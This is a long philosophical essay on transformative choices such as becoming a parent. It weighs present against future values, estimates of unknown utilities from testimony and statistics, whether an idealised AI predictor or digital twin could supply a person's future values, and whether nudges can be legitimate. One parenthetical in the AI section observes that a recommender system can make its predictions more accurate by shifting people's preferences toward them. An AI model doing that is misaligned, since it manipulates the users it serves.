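Perhaps the persimmon seems a poor reason because people normally want fruit only if they will like it. A harder case is someone who doesn't care now whether she will enjoy her food on Friday. On the strict view, she has no reason to order the chocolate. The defender of present values must either accept this or admit that some later likings count whether or not a person cares about them now. The second option seems more plausible, and it would change the view little, since Pyotr still wouldn't have to keep his land.

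### Selling out

Ideals are also where counting later satisfaction goes most badly wrong. Pettigrew raises the problem against his own method of averaging. Suppose an activist gives equal weight to her past, present and later selves. Her past and present selves rate her society at 2 because it is oppressive. By campaigning she could make it less oppressive, and all three selves would rate the improved society at 4. Or she could leave it alone and train herself to approve of it, so that her later self rates it at *k*. The two options score:

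- Campaigning: (4 + 4 + 4)/3 = 4
- Adapting: (2 + 2 + *k*)/3

She should therefore adapt if *k* is above 8. Pettigrew finds it intolerable that anyone should prefer this to changing the society. In milder cases, where the society is very different from what she values but isn't oppressive, he thinks people would still accuse her of selling out.

His remedy is to give less weight to selves whose values are further from the present ones. This also handles the case of Fernando, who wants to commit part of his pension to charity before he loses interest in giving. The more strongly the retired Fernando would object, the further his values are from the present Fernando's and the less they count, so extreme values alone can't settle the decision in his favor. The present-values view gives the same verdicts more simply, because it gives the later self's approval no weight of its own.

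### Being glad afterwards

If later values have no authority of their own, it is odd that people so often choose by imagining how they will feel afterwards. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman examines this habit in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* (2009). One evening she was deciding whether to work on a paper or go to a movie. She realised that if she worked, she would be glad of it the next day, and she concluded that she should work. (By "glad" she doesn't mean happy. She means preferring, all things considered, what happened to what would have happened otherwise.)

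A fourteen-year-old could reason in the same way that she should conceive a child now, because she would love the child and wouldn't wish she had waited. This is clearly bad reasoning, but it is hard to see what is wrong with it. The fault is obvious in some other cases, such as when a drug warps someone's perceptions so that she is glad she took it, or when an expedition turns up misleading evidence that convinces her she has made an important discovery. But the young mother needn't be unreasonable or misinformed. She may even grant that things would have gone much better if she had waited and had a different child, and still prefer that this child exists.

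Arguably, the girl will be glad whatever she does. If she waits, she may have a son in her twenties, love him, and be glad that she waited. So gladness can't show that she *must* conceive now. Harman also argues that the girl can choose wrongly even if she will be glad afterwards. Her life will go so much better if she waits that conceiving at fourteen would be unreasonable, and an ordinary fourteen-year-old can see this.

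Asking which choice would make a person gladder doesn't help. Harman imagines Mary, who has four children and is barely making ends meet. With a fifth, Mary and the other four would all be considerably worse off. But if she had a fifth, she would find the thought of that child not existing unbearable, whereas if she didn't, she would be only mildly glad, because people don't feel as strongly about prudence as they do about love. Mary's case should worry anyone impressed by how strongly the parent in the running example prefers her life, because love for a child could produce a preference like that even if having the child had been a mistake.

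Harman thinks the bad reasoning relies on a principle she calls Reflection for Desires. The principle is that a person should prefer something now if she reasonably believes that she will later reasonably prefer it, and that she won't then be in a worse position to know or evaluate the facts. Harman argues that this is false even if the parallel principle for beliefs is true. Beliefs always aim at the truth, which doesn't change, but what it is reasonable to prefer depends partly on whom a person loves, and this does change. Once the girl has a child, her love for him makes it reasonable to prefer that he exists, but she doesn't have that love before she conceives.

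Harman applies the same reasoning to a couple whose baby, Stevie, is deaf and could have a cochlear implant. If they decline it, he will probably grow up to be a happy deaf adult whose deafness has shaped his character and friendships. They will love him as he is and won't wish he had become someone so different. Harman thinks this later preference would be perfectly reasonable, but that they should still choose the implant. She also thinks people can reasonably be glad of a terrible experience that made them who they are, though it would have been unreasonable to want it beforehand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a milder case from Cashman and Cushman, who suggest that people can learn valuable lessons from moral failure even though they don't want to fail on purpose.

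For Harman, later gladness is still usually good evidence that a choice is right, as it was with the paper. Pettigrew disagrees, and thinks reasoning from later gladness always rests on the wrong comparison. He imagines a cafeteria with two menus. The first comes with a pill that makes a person love lemon sorbet and dark chocolate ice cream, but the chocolate more, followed by the sorbet. The second comes with a pill that makes her hate both, but the chocolate slightly less, followed by the chocolate. Only the second menu would leave her preferring the dessert she got to the other one, but the first is obviously better, because she would love what she was eating. If she wants to enjoy her dessert, she can see this by her present values, without asking which menu she would be glad to have chosen.

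Harman's argument weakens the case for deferring to the parent's 9, since much of it may come from love for a child who doesn't exist yet. But it doesn't show that the woman's present values should decide instead. The fourteen-year-old should wait because waiting would be better, and that would be true even if she badly wanted a baby now. For Harman, then, an earlier preference can be as wrong as a later one.

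Pettigrew's version of the case comes closer to supporting present values. Deborah has a virus, and if she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. Waiting three months would remove this risk. She will come to value having her child equally highly whichever child she has, so her later values don't favor either choice, and her present preference for a child without the illness decides between them. However, the case shows only that present values can break a tie, not that they would outweigh later values that favored the other choice.

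### Choosing for a child

Parents make some transformative choices for children who have hardly any present values to consult. Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, examines the idea that a parent may do something to a child because the child will be glad of it later. Often this seems sensible, as with piano lessons. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin described parental paternalism as a wager that the child will eventually recognise its wisdom. But Howard also retells a story about an old clown of the Fratellini family who blessed his father for breaking his legs in childhood so that he would walk comically. Even if the father could have predicted this gratitude, he was obviously wrong to break his son's legs.

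John Rawls had drawn a stronger conclusion from an imaginary psychiatrist who considers using shock therapy to make a patient give up one philosophical belief for another. Rawls thought the patient's later endorsement would be irrelevant to whether the psychiatrist may do this. Howard agrees that the treatment can't be permissible merely because it would make the patient approve of it. But all values have causes, including education that nobody objects to, and the patient might come to have independent reasons for her new values. So Howard asks how the later approval would come about, and what the person would think if the parent or doctor had acted differently.

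The clown's approval of his injury may be an adaptive preference. In Jon Elster's account, which Howard follows, people whose options shrink come to prefer something they can still have, without realising it. The father can foresee this danger even if he thinks clowning is the best profession in the world, since he would be breaking the boy's legs to narrow his life to clowning. If he leaves the legs alone, the boy will be glad of that too, and there is no similar reason to distrust his gladness. So the father is permitted to refrain, and he can't use his son's later gratitude to justify the injury.

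Howard doesn't share Harman's view that being deaf is worse than hearing, and thinks Stevie could reasonably be glad of either decision. His later attitudes therefore can't settle the matter, and his parents have to keep deliberating on other grounds. Howard does think later attitudes can justify a choice when the person would reasonably be glad of it and would reasonably regret the alternative, and she applies this test to people choosing for themselves as well. The test doesn't settle the choice for the woman in the running example, because she would be glad either way. But unlike Stevie, she already has values of her own, and these are an obvious place to look for the other grounds she needs.

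### Preferences about one's own preferences

So far, present values have meant what a person wants for her life and for the world. But people also have preferences about what they prefer. Suppose Pyotr and Giang each foresee a change in their values. Pyotr dreads the change, while Giang hopes for it because he would like to care somewhat less about seriousness and more about frivolity. A rule of acting only on one's present priorities would suit Pyotr but would keep Giang as he is.

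The natural amendment is to let a person's preferences about their own preferences decide. Pettigrew finds something close to this in Ullmann-Margalit and applies it to adoption. Suppose someone would now rather remain childless but wishes he preferred being a parent. Under the amended rule, he should adopt. In one version of the rule, he does whatever will bring his preferences into line with the ones he wishes he had. In another, he rates each option by every set of values he might have and weights each set by how much he now wants to have it.

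To see how the second version works, suppose the woman in the running example wishes she had a parent's values. She gives them a weight of 0.7 and her own a weight of 0.3. Then:

- Having the child: 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 4 = 7.5
- Staying childless: 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 6 = 3.9

Under this rule, she should have the child. The calculation needs a common scale, as Pettigrew's average of selves does. But here the weights reflect what she wants to be like, not what she owes to a later self, and the parent's low rating of childlessness also counts. The parent's values have influence because of a wish the woman has now, so she can follow the rule without granting them any authority of their own.

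Pettigrew's objection that such wishes may change along with the preferences they concern applies to this rule too. Appealing to a third level of preferences doesn't help, because these may change as well, and most people have nothing above the third level anyway. (Pettigrew's example of the third level is someone who wishes he preferred Handel to *The X Factor*, but hates himself for the snobbery of wishing it.)

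Someone who already thinks that present values have authority can answer this by using present preferences at every level. But that answer assumes the view in dispute. The amendment can make the present-values view more flexible, but it can't be an argument for that view.

Pettigrew's other objection, that nothing gives the higher preference priority, is harder to answer. The man who watches *The X Factor* could learn to love Handel, or he could stop wishing he loved Handel. Reflection may expose an inconsistency in his preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. But if his values are already rational, Pettigrew sees no standard by which reflection could improve them.

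He seems right that the higher preference shouldn't always take priority. A girl may want to study but wish that she didn't, because her family has taught her that ambition is unbecoming in a woman. It would be perverse to tell her that this wish is her deeper self and that her desire to study is an obstacle. Giang's wish is more attractive, but that may be because a little frivolity would be good for him.

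### Values that a person ought to lose

The girl's case leads to the hardest objection to the view. If people had always chosen by their present values and been able to make their choices binding, many would still be living by what they cared about at fifteen, and others would have kept the prejudices they grew up with.

Suppose Pyotr has a young neighbour who is also due to inherit an estate, but who despises the peasants and thinks they should never own land. He has seen friends soften towards them after a few years at university and fears that he will too. So he signs a document that will stop him from ever giving his land away, and makes his wife promise never to void it. Years later he has come to respect the peasants, and he begs her to release him. Most people who want Anna to keep her promise would probably want the neighbour's wife to break hers. But the two young men reasoned in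 the same way. Some of the sympathy for the young Pyotr must therefore come from thinking that his values were better than the ones that replaced them, not from his having held them when he signed.

A defender of present values can reply that they don't lock a person in unless she wants them to, because they may include a wish to be corrected. Few people think they are right about everything. A fifteen-year-old knows that she has changed her mind about a lot since she was ten, and she may want to leave room to do so again. Even the neighbour may want to treat people as they deserve and merely be wrong about what peasants deserve. If so, he already has a reason not to sign, because the document would keep him from acting on what he might learn.

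This is a good reply for people who have the wish to be corrected, but accepting it means conceding a lot. Once the neighbour wants correction, his present opinion of the peasants no longer settles what he should do, and a later opinion can overrule it if it really is a correction. He can't identify corrections by checking them against his present opinion, since a correction would disagree with it. Asking his later self won't settle the question either. The older Pyotr would no doubt say that experience had corrected his youthful socialism, though the young Pyotr would call the same change corruption.

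The reply also doesn't address the case of someone who doesn't want correction. If the neighbour is sure of his contempt and wants to keep it whatever he learns, the view implies that he is right, by his own standards, to sign. Its defender can say that he acts wrongly but not irrationally. That is consistent, and it may be all that a theory of rational choice can offer. She could instead deny any authority to morally intolerable values, much as Pettigrew considers giving no weight to a later self who has come to approve of oppression. But then the values' authority would depend on their quality rather than on when a person holds them.

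The woman deciding whether to have a child may also want to care about what is really worth caring about. If she does, and she suspects that parents have learned something about this, her present values no longer simply favour staying childless. They give her a reason to find out whether becoming a parent would correct her values or only replace them.

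## Whether testimony, statistics or AI can supply the missing value

Paul's argument from missing value implies that the woman in the running example can't find out the parent's 9 before she becomes a parent. If Paul is right, she has nothing to enter for the parent in Pettigrew's average. Many of Paul's critics reply that the later value is only uncertain and that a person can estimate it as she estimates other things she doesn't know.

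### Treating an unknown utility as an unknown fact

The learner driver weighted passing and failing by her credences, and Pettigrew proposed in 2015 that people treat unknown utilities in the same way. As the International Encyclopedia of Ethics (2020) describes his proposal, a person uses empirical evidence to assign credences to the different values that an outcome might have for her. How much she will value parenthood is then one more fact about the world that she is unsure of:

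V(*a*) = Σ P(*a* will have utility *u* for her ‖ *a*) × *u*

Suppose the woman has talked to friends and read some surveys. She now thinks there is a 0.7 probability that as a parent she would value having the child at 9, and a 0.3 probability that she would value it at only 2. The expected value is:

0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 2 = 6.9

If only the parent's rating of parenthood counted, she should have the child, because 6.9 is more than the 6 she assigns to staying childless. The same would be true if the probability of a 9 were anything above 4/7, or about 0.57. She can work this out without knowing what parenthood is like.

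Paul said that the utility of tasting durian is "not defined", which is a stronger claim than that it is unknown. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, show that if such utilities are undefined, decision theory would hardly ever apply. They imagine that Mary, the scientist from the black-and-white room, has escaped and that someone asks her on a date. She has a tiny credence that the date will eventually lead to parenthood. The expected utility of accepting therefore includes the utility of parenthood multiplied by that credence, and if one term in the sum is undefined, so is the sum. Nearly every decision likewise has some chance of leading to a new kind of experience. Paul has since concentrated on high-stakes decisions, but that doesn't remove the difficulty, because a low-stakes decision like Mary's can have a small chance of a high-stakes result.

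The method may still fail for some experiences. The International Encyclopedia of Ethics mentions an argument that a religious transformation might have infinite value or disvalue, with unknown probabilities. If a person gave any credence at all to an infinite value, it would outweigh every finite term in her calculation. Having a child doesn't seem to raise this problem.

### Evidence from people who have had the experience

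The woman still needs evidence for the 0.7 and the 0.3. Dougherty and colleagues argue that testimony can provide it, using a case they call the Mystery Closet. Mary reads about a funfair attraction that gives customers an extremely rare experience. Thousands of people have tried it, all of them say they greatly valued it, and entry is free. Mary has no idea what happens in the closet, but she should obviously go in. So she can have good evidence of how valuable an experience would be for her without knowing what it is like.

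Behaviour is evidence too. Anyone watching a dog race up and down a beach with its tail wagging can tell that it is having a good time, although nobody knows what it is like to be a dog. A lifelong teetotaller can likewise tell that a laughing drunk is enjoying herself.

Testimony is usually more mixed than it is about the closet. Dougherty and colleagues think that if half of the people who try durian quite like it and the other half find it slightly nauseating, Mary should give each possibility a credence of 0.5. They report that Paul accepts this use of testimony in both cases but sees a special problem when reports vary widely, as they often do about new experiences. In her 2019 replies, Paul also grants that expert advice can fill the gap in one sense, because people can learn from it about values they can't discover for themselves, though not what the experience is like.

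These concessions seem to show that a person can sometimes know a later value in advance, at least when the evidence is good. Dougherty and colleagues also offer an explanation of why this seemed impossible. A person may not know what a particular experience is like, or she may not know which of several experiences she will have. Paul's would-be vampire can't tell whether she will relish chicken blood or be disgusted by it, which is ordinary uncertainty about what will happen.

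Parents' love may distort their testimony. In earlier work, Harman argued that a parent's love can make it reasonable for her to be glad that her child exists even if her life is worse as a result. In *Transformative experiences and reliance on moral testimony* (2015), she considers the objection that parents don't realise this and therefore overstate how good parenthood has been for them. She accepts that their testimony could go wrong in this way, but still thinks it is generally reasonable to rely on what people say about the value of their lives. The woman can also ask parents about their sleep, their friendships and how often they enjoy their day. Their answers are less likely to be statements of love than if she asks whether they are glad they had their children, to which almost any parent will say yes.

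### Reasoning from similar experiences

The woman can also use what she knows about herself. If someone who has never tasted Vegemite learns that it is intensely salty and savoury, and she has hated anchovies and soy sauce, she can infer that she will probably hate it too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a model by Zimmerman and Ullman of how people make such inferences. The model sorts foods into nested kinds, so that grapes are a kind of fruit and fruit is a kind of food, and it treats shape as a better guide to taste than colour. A man who sees a yellow grape for the first time can therefore infer from its shape that it will taste more like the green grapes he has eaten than like green broccoli. The model can also assign a value to novelty itself, and a larger one if the new thing belongs to no familiar kind.

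How well this method works for parenthood depends on how much similar experience the person has had. Harman suggests that helping to bring up a much younger sibling provides some evidence. According to the Stanford entry, Paul replies that someone with similar enough experience may already have been transformed, so having a child would not be transformative for her. This reply preserves Paul's definition but makes transformation a matter of degree, since most people considering parenthood have looked after a child at least briefly. The method is weakest for gaining a new sense, because a man born deaf has had no experience much like hearing and has to rely mainly on other people.

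He may still know how he has reacted to other kinds of big change. The International Encyclopedia of Ethics reports the philosopher Collins's suggestion that a person can learn from earlier transformative choices, such as a change of career, that she tends to dislike upheaval both before and after it happens. This would be some evidence of how she would react to parenthood, even if changing careers was nothing like becoming a parent.

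### Not knowing which group one belongs to

Statistics about parents in general may not apply to a particular woman. The philosopher Moss gives an example about childbirth, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Suppose half of the women who give birth describe the experience as miraculous, but only 10% of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who might decline one doesn't know that her chance of a miraculous experience is 50%, because she can't rule out that it is 10%. With a transformative experience, it may not even be obvious which traits affect the chances.

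The same thing could happen with the woman's 0.7. If a quarter of parents raised their child alone, and 40% of them valued having the child at 9, compared with 80% of other parents, the overall proportion would be 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.7.

| Group | Probability of 9 | Expected value of having the child |
|---|---|---|
| All parents | 0.7 | 6.9 |
| Parents raising a child alone | 0.4 | 4.8 |
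| Other parents | 0.8 | 7.6 |

The woman doesn't know whether her relationship will last, so she doesn't know which of these figures applies to her. But she can still calculate an expected utility, because that requires only credences. If she thinks she is equally likely to be in either of the two smaller groups, her credence in the outcome worth 9 should be 0.6, and the expected utility of having the child is 6.2. Moss's argument shows that she lacks a kind of knowledge, but she can still have a reasonable estimate.

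It is harder when she doesn't know which groups matter or how likely she is to be in them. Dougherty and colleagues compare such evidence with a case from the philosopher Adam Elga. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It is very unclear how confident anyone should be that the next object will be toothpaste. Some philosophers say people should respond to such evidence with a range of credences. If the woman can say only that the probability of the outcome worth 9 is between 0.4 and 0.8, the expected value of having the child is between 4.8 and 7.6, and she can't tell whether it is more than 6.

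Dougherty and colleagues regard this as a familiar problem of poor evidence, not one specific to transformation. They seem right, but this is little comfort to the woman, since evidence about the biggest decisions is often poor.

### Other people's utility numbers

Good statistics about parents' utilities would still leave the problem of scale. Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, takes up the philosopher Isaacs's argument that the number another person assigns to an outcome is useless on its own. Translating it requires at least two anchor points at which the two people's scales can be matched.

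For example, suppose a parent rates her life with her child at 14 on her own scale. Suppose also that the woman somehow knew that each of two other outcomes was as valuable to her as to the parent, and that the parent rates these outcomes at 2 and 10 while the woman rates them at 3 and 7. Eight points on the parent's scale would then equal four on the woman's, so she could convert the parent's ratings by halving them and adding 2. The 14 would become a 9. Villiger thinks that outcomes that could anchor the two scales in this way don't seem to exist.

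The 6.9 depends on them because it comes from weighing the size of a possible gain against the size of a possible loss. The Mystery Closet case does not, because everyone who went in was glad they did and no one gives up anything by going in. So the case for relying on testimony is strongest where people agree, and they agree less about parenthood.

Surveys usually ask for something less demanding, such as a rating on a seven-point scale from "extremely unliked" to "extremely liked". Villiger objects that the steps may not be equal, that respondents may understand the words differently from the person deciding, and that liking an outcome is only part of its value. Averaging over thousands of people should reduce the effect of individual differences in how they use the words, but it won't help if becoming a parent changes how nearly everyone uses them.

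### Whether the choice would still be her own

Paul's worry about authenticity remains even if the numbers are right. She imagines Anne, who has always thought having a child would make her miserable but decides to have one simply because she knows it will maximise her utility. Paul finds this bizarre because Anne ignores her own preferences in favour of external evidence.

Dougherty and colleagues don't find Anne bizarre. She used to believe she would dislike being a parent, and she changed her mind when she learned how other parents feel. They distinguish two things a "first-personal" choice might involve: imagining the experience from the inside and trying to satisfy one's own preferences. Anne hasn't imagined being a parent from the inside, but she is trying to satisfy her own preferences. Customers of the Mystery Closet also rely entirely on strangers, and nobody would call their choice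 inauthentic.

The reply works if Anne was wrong about what would suit her as she is now. It is less convincing if parenthood would make her happy by changing what she cares about. Then the evidence is about preferences she doesn't yet have, and she can ask why she should try to satisfy them.

### What an ideal AI system could add

Villiger asks whether AI could do better than surveys and friends. He makes three assumptions in its favour: that the person consulting the system is already rational, that the system has no biases or other defects and so draws the right conclusions wherever the relevant data exist, and that the person can judge roughly how accurate these conclusions are.

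Villiger thinks such a system would plainly help with ordinary choices. With a better weather forecast, for example, people less often carry an umbrella for nothing or get wet without one. The system could also help with hard choices in Chang's sense, such as a choice between becoming a physician and becoming a philosopher when neither career is better and they aren't exactly equal. A language model might mention a consideration that the person then adopts as her reason for committing herself to one career. Villiger thinks the reason becomes hers when she recognises and endorses it, even though a machine wrote the words. Simply following the machine's verdict would not count as committing herself.

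Villiger thinks transformative choices are different because the relevant data don't exist. A system might try to skip values and infer preferences directly from behaviour, as Netflix does with films. But people choosing whether to have a first child don't know which option is better for them, so their choices reveal little about the value of having one. (A system can also make its predictions more accurate by shifting people's preferences towards them.) Villiger's point applies less to people who have already changed. Parents deciding whether to have a second child know what having the first was like, so their choices are at least rough evidence of what parents want.

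The most promising tool he considers is the patient preference predictor, from medicine. When someone else has to decide on an unconscious patient's treatment, it would use the preferences of similar people to estimate what she would choose. In 2024, Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised version that would also draw on the patient's own emails, blog posts and social media. One bioethicist has suggested that this version might help to justify overruling a conscious patient whose decision conflicts with her deeper commitments. If a system could identify a patient's values that accurately, perhaps it could also show the woman how much she would value having a child.

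Villiger argues that an AI system could not supply the missing value, because the values it predicted would either not be the woman's own or not be about the outcome that would transform her. Her data can't be used to predict how she would value parenthood without some generalisation that connects the two. The system might have learned from other people that those who watch more baby videos value parenthood more. Her viewing history would then only place her in a narrower group, and the predicted value would be the group's. Or the system might generalise from her alone, having found that she gets more out of an option the more warmly she has written about it beforehand. That generalisation is about her own values, but it isn't about parenthood, which she has never experienced. Villiger adds that the two kinds of prediction might disagree, and asks how she should then decide.

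### Whether a prediction has to rest on one's own values

The dilemma seems to rest on confusing what a prediction is about with the evidence for it. When a doctor tells a patient that a drug will probably relieve her pain, the prediction is about her, even though the evidence comes from trials on other people. Similarly, an estimate based on other parents can be an estimate of how much the woman herself would value having a child.

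The two kinds of evidence can also be combined. If researchers followed many people from well before their first child until years afterwards, a system could learn how what they wrote beforehand related to their later ratings. It could then apply this to the woman's own writing. Villiger would say that this still only assigns her to a group, which is true, but a prediction made that way can still be accurate. If evidence about parents and evidence about her own past disagreed, she could give more weight to whichever had predicted better for other people.

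Villiger also can't easily object to a value because of where it came from, since his account of hard choices lets a person adopt a reason that a machine wrote. He could answer that she can examine a reason before adopting it but can't examine the 9. That difference is real, but people reasonably act on many figures they can't check, provided that the source has a good record.

A prediction therefore only has to be accurate to supply the missing value. Villiger's case is stronger on how hard accuracy would be to get. People who choose to have children presumably tend to be those who expected to like it, so their ratings may be a poor guide for someone who would rather not. Nobody lives both lives, so there is no record of how the same person would have rated each of them. Without anchor points, it is also hard to say what would make a prediction of a utility accurate. If the system forecasts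 a 9 and the parent later reports a 9, that doesn't show that it is a 9 on the scale the woman is using now. These gaps in the data would remain even if AI drew the right conclusions from the data it has.

Villiger anticipates the reply that only accuracy matters, and supposes for the sake of argument that the predictions are accurate. The woman would then know how much she would value each outcome and how her values would shift. He thinks she would still be alienated from the person she would become. He considers whether a digital twin might help, which would be a language model trained on her personal data and altered to represent the effects of parenthood. She could then talk to a simulation of herself as a parent.

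Villiger points out that this is far from feasible, not least because the change depends on which child she has. He also doubts that it would be much use, because the twin would only imitate someone who had been through parenthood, and she could talk instead to a real parent who used to be like her. An accurate twin might resemble her more closely than any real parent does. But she couldn't tell from the conversation whether it was accurate, and a twin that sounded just like her could be very persuasive even if its account of her future was wrong.

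### What a prediction leaves open

Villiger's last argument is that AI can't determine how much weight later preferences should have compared with present ones, because this is a normative question. In the running example, if the woman's present self has weight *w* and the forecast for her as a parent is uncertain, having the child scores 4*w* + 6.9(1 − *w*), which exceeds 6 only if *w* is below about 0.31. If a perfect predictor showed that she would certainly value having the child at 9, the limit would be 0.6, as before. The predictor might also identify the weight most people use, or the weight she would favour once she was a parent, but she would still have to decide whether to use either.

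He concludes that the rational choice would remain undetermined even with perfect predictions. That goes too far, because a perfect prediction can change what someone ought to do if they have already settled on a weight. Suppose the woman counts her two selves equally. With the uncertain forecast, having the child scores 5.45, and she should stay childless. With a forecast of a certain 9, it scores 6.5, and she should have the child.

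Some people decline to defer to later values even when they know exactly what those values would be. In one experiment, Zimmerman and Ullman asked people to imagine two doors, one leading to five minutes of mildly painful electric shock and the other to five minutes of petting a puppy. Before opening a door, they could press a button that would make the shock more pleasant to them than the puppy until the five minutes were over. Only 31 of 64 participants said they would press it. In a similar experiment where the button made the puppy more enjoyable instead, 71% would have pressed it. An imaginary five-minute change is very different from parenthood, and the experiment can't show who was right. But the people who refused to press the first button had been told how they would feel about the shock, so a lack of information about their later values doesn't explain their refusal.

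Even a perfect forecast of a person's later values therefore doesn't establish how much authority those values should have. A good enough system could forecast the contentment of someone about to have a lobotomy as accurately as it forecasts a parent's. Before the woman gives the 9 much weight, she also has reason to ask how she would come to hold it and whether she would have learned something in the process.

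## Whether a change of values is learning or replacement

A forecast that the woman will rate parenthood at 9 could come true in two ways. Looking after a child may show her something true about that life that she had missed, in which case her old rating of 4 was too low. Or having a child may replace her values without teaching her anything, much as the button in Zimmerman and Ullman's experiment would make a shock pleasant. She has more reason to defer to the 9 in the first case, so it matters whether anyone could tell the two apart. The obvious way to tell is to ask her afterwards whether she approves of the change.

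### Approval that the change produces

Governments face a version of this question when they design nudges. A nudge, as the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein use the word, makes people more likely to choose an option without taking away the others. For example, a cafeteria might list healthy dishes first because people tend to favour what they see first. Thaler and Sunstein mostly wanted nudges to serve goals people already had, so they proposed that a nudge is legitimate if it leaves people better off "as judged by themselves".

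In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2023) interprets this test as depending on the answer the person would give after the nudge if she had all the relevant evidence, as much time as she needed and no irrational habits of thought. Nobody has to actually question her. She also has to be glad that somebody nudged her, not only glad of what she chose, because some people would rather make their own mistakes.

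Sunstein himself later argued, in a 2019 draft with Paul that Pettigrew discusses, that the test often gives the wrong answer when a nudge changes a person's values. Suppose Pettigrew prefers his child-free life and the government nudges him into adopting. He comes to love the child and is glad of the nudge, so the nudge passes the test, although it pushed him towards something he didn't want and made him want it only afterwards. In a more sinister version, Pettigrew imagines that the government used subliminal messages and emotional blackmail. He is still glad when he finds out, because nothing now matters more to him than raising this child.

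The ideal conditions don't help much here, because more evidence and better logic would only correct mistakes he makes in pursuing his new values.

In *As Judged by Themselves*, the published version, Paul and Sunstein (2025) call the test "indeterminate" for transformative choices, because people might be happy whichever option they chose. A government could nudge half of all undecided couples towards having children and the other half away from it, and both nudges might pass the test. They think comparing how well people's lives go might settle such cases, but they see serious questions about whether the lives can be compared.

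### Pettigrew's revised test

Pettigrew also has a counterexample to the rule that people must favour the choice before the nudge as well as after it. This rule would exclude the nudge to adopt, because he doesn't want a child beforehand. But suppose a man rates parenthood at 128 and staying childless at 120. If he adopts, he will become gloomier about his life in general and rate parenthood at 12 and childlessness at 8. He favours adopting both before and after, but it would take him from a life he rates at 120 to one he rates at 12.

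Pettigrew therefore keeps the two times but changes what the person consults at each. She should judge the nudge by the weighted average of her selves' values that he thinks she should use for any decision. In his illustration, the present self has three times the weight of the later one:

| Case | Parenthood, rated before | Parenthood, rated after adopting | Weighted average | Staying childless |
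|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy parent | 8 | 128 | ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38 | 12 |
| Unhappy parent | 128 | 12 | ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99 | 120 |

The nudge is illegitimate for the unhappy parent, as it should be. For the happy parent it is legitimate, provided he gives his new present self more weight than his past one after adopting. This is surprising because Pettigrew introduced the happy parent as someone it seems wrong to nudge. With these numbers, the nudge would be illegitimate only if the man gave his present self more than about 97% of the weight.

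In practice the test would permit few nudges of this kind. The government would have to find out how much weight people give their different selves, and many people have never thought about it. If someone hasn't settled on weights, Pettigrew would allow the nudge only if there were strong evidence that she would settle on ones that favour it. Otherwise the government would be shaping its citizens' goals, which he compares to putting party political propaganda in schools.

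However, the test shares a weakness of the average, which counts a later self's enthusiasm no matter what caused it. If a drug made the man rate parenthood at 128, his average would still be 38. The test may be a fair way to decide when a government can nudge someone, but it can't distinguish learning from replacement.

### How much approval can show

Bayes' rule, which gives the credence a person should have after seeing some evidence, shows why later approval is so weak. Suppose the woman is 60% confident that the change in parents' values is learning and 40% confident that it is replacement. (The numbers are only an illustration, and a real change may be some of each.) For any evidence E:

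P(learning | E) = P(E | learning) × 0.6 / [P(E | learning) × 0.6 + P(E | replacement) × 0.4]

If 95% of parents would endorse their new values whichever had happened, then hearing a parent endorse them leaves her where she was:

0.95 × 0.6 / (0.95 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.4) = 0.6

The 95% endorsement rate doesn't change her confidence in learning, because the rate is the same for learning and replacement. If replacement led to endorsement only, say, 80% of the time, her confidence would rise to just 0.64.

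Now suppose there is some check that people pass with probability 0.9 if they have learned something and 0.3 if their values have merely been replaced. If parents pass it, her confidence becomes:

0.9 × 0.6 / (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4) = 0.54 / 0.66 ≈ 0.82

If they fail, it drops to about 0.18. A second, equally good check would raise the 0.82 to about 0.93, but only if it was independent of the first. If the same thing lets people with replaced values pass both checks, the second pass adds little.

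She also shouldn't assume that values usually change through learning. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), a paper on how people's preferences change as they interact with AI, surveys several other causes. People reorganise what they care about as they age and their roles change. Acting on a preference can alter it. Preferences can also change with time alone. For example, someone who plans to wait for a reward may want an immediate one as the moment of choice gets close.

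### Possible checks and how they fail

A change looks more like learning if the later self has reasons for it that the earlier self would have recognised. Suppose the mother says she used to treasure her free evenings, but now realises that she spent most of them watching programmes she didn't enjoy. The childless woman can check this against her own evenings. But a mother who had simply fallen in love with her child could think of the same reason afterwards. It would be better to ask the woman beforehand what would change her mind, and then see whether that is what happened.

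This check can also be too strict. Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, considers someone who notices that caring about her appearance fits badly with her deeper commitment to equality, or that as a feminist she ought to care about a kind of activism that doesn't interest her. She can see this from the values she already has. But Callard points out that concluding she ought to value something isn't the same as valuing it, and that even if she did change, she would only be working out what she was already committed to. If learning always had to start from reasons the earlier self accepts, nobody could learn to value anything really new to them.

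Another test is to tell people what caused the change and see whether their new values survive. This is a good way to expose values that rest on a false belief, since a convert who discovers that somebody staged the miracle that won him over may well lose his faith. But it doesn't expose attachments. The father whom the government manipulated knows exactly how it was done and is still glad, and on Harman's account his love makes this reasonable. It might be more revealing to ask whether he would recommend adoption to a friend who is like he used to be. If he has learned that parenthood is better than he thought, he has some reason to recommend it, but his love for his own child doesn't give him one. A person can also learn something from a change that had a silly cause. Someone who first went to concerts to impress a date may now hear what is good in the music.

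Reaching the same values by different routes also seems to be some evidence of learning. If those who planned to have children, those who had them by accident and those who adopted all come to care about similar things, the peculiarities of one route can't explain it. But people who start in very different places may still end up in the same position, with the same interests to protect, and that could explain their shared values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the philosopher Morton's point that students can enter elite universities with no wish to preserve the elite and leave as members of it who want to protect its interests.

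Comparing people who move in opposite directions would help distinguish learning from replacement. Pettigrew mentions evidence that emigrants' values shift towards those of their new country. Suppose people who moved from country A to country B took on B's values, and people who moved from B to A took on A's. They can't both have discovered that the other country's values were better, and the simplest explanation is that both groups were fitting in. Failure to converge is harder to interpret, because if more than one set of values is reasonable, as Pettigrew thinks in the case of Franklin's two rankings of charities, people could learn a lot and still end up with different values.

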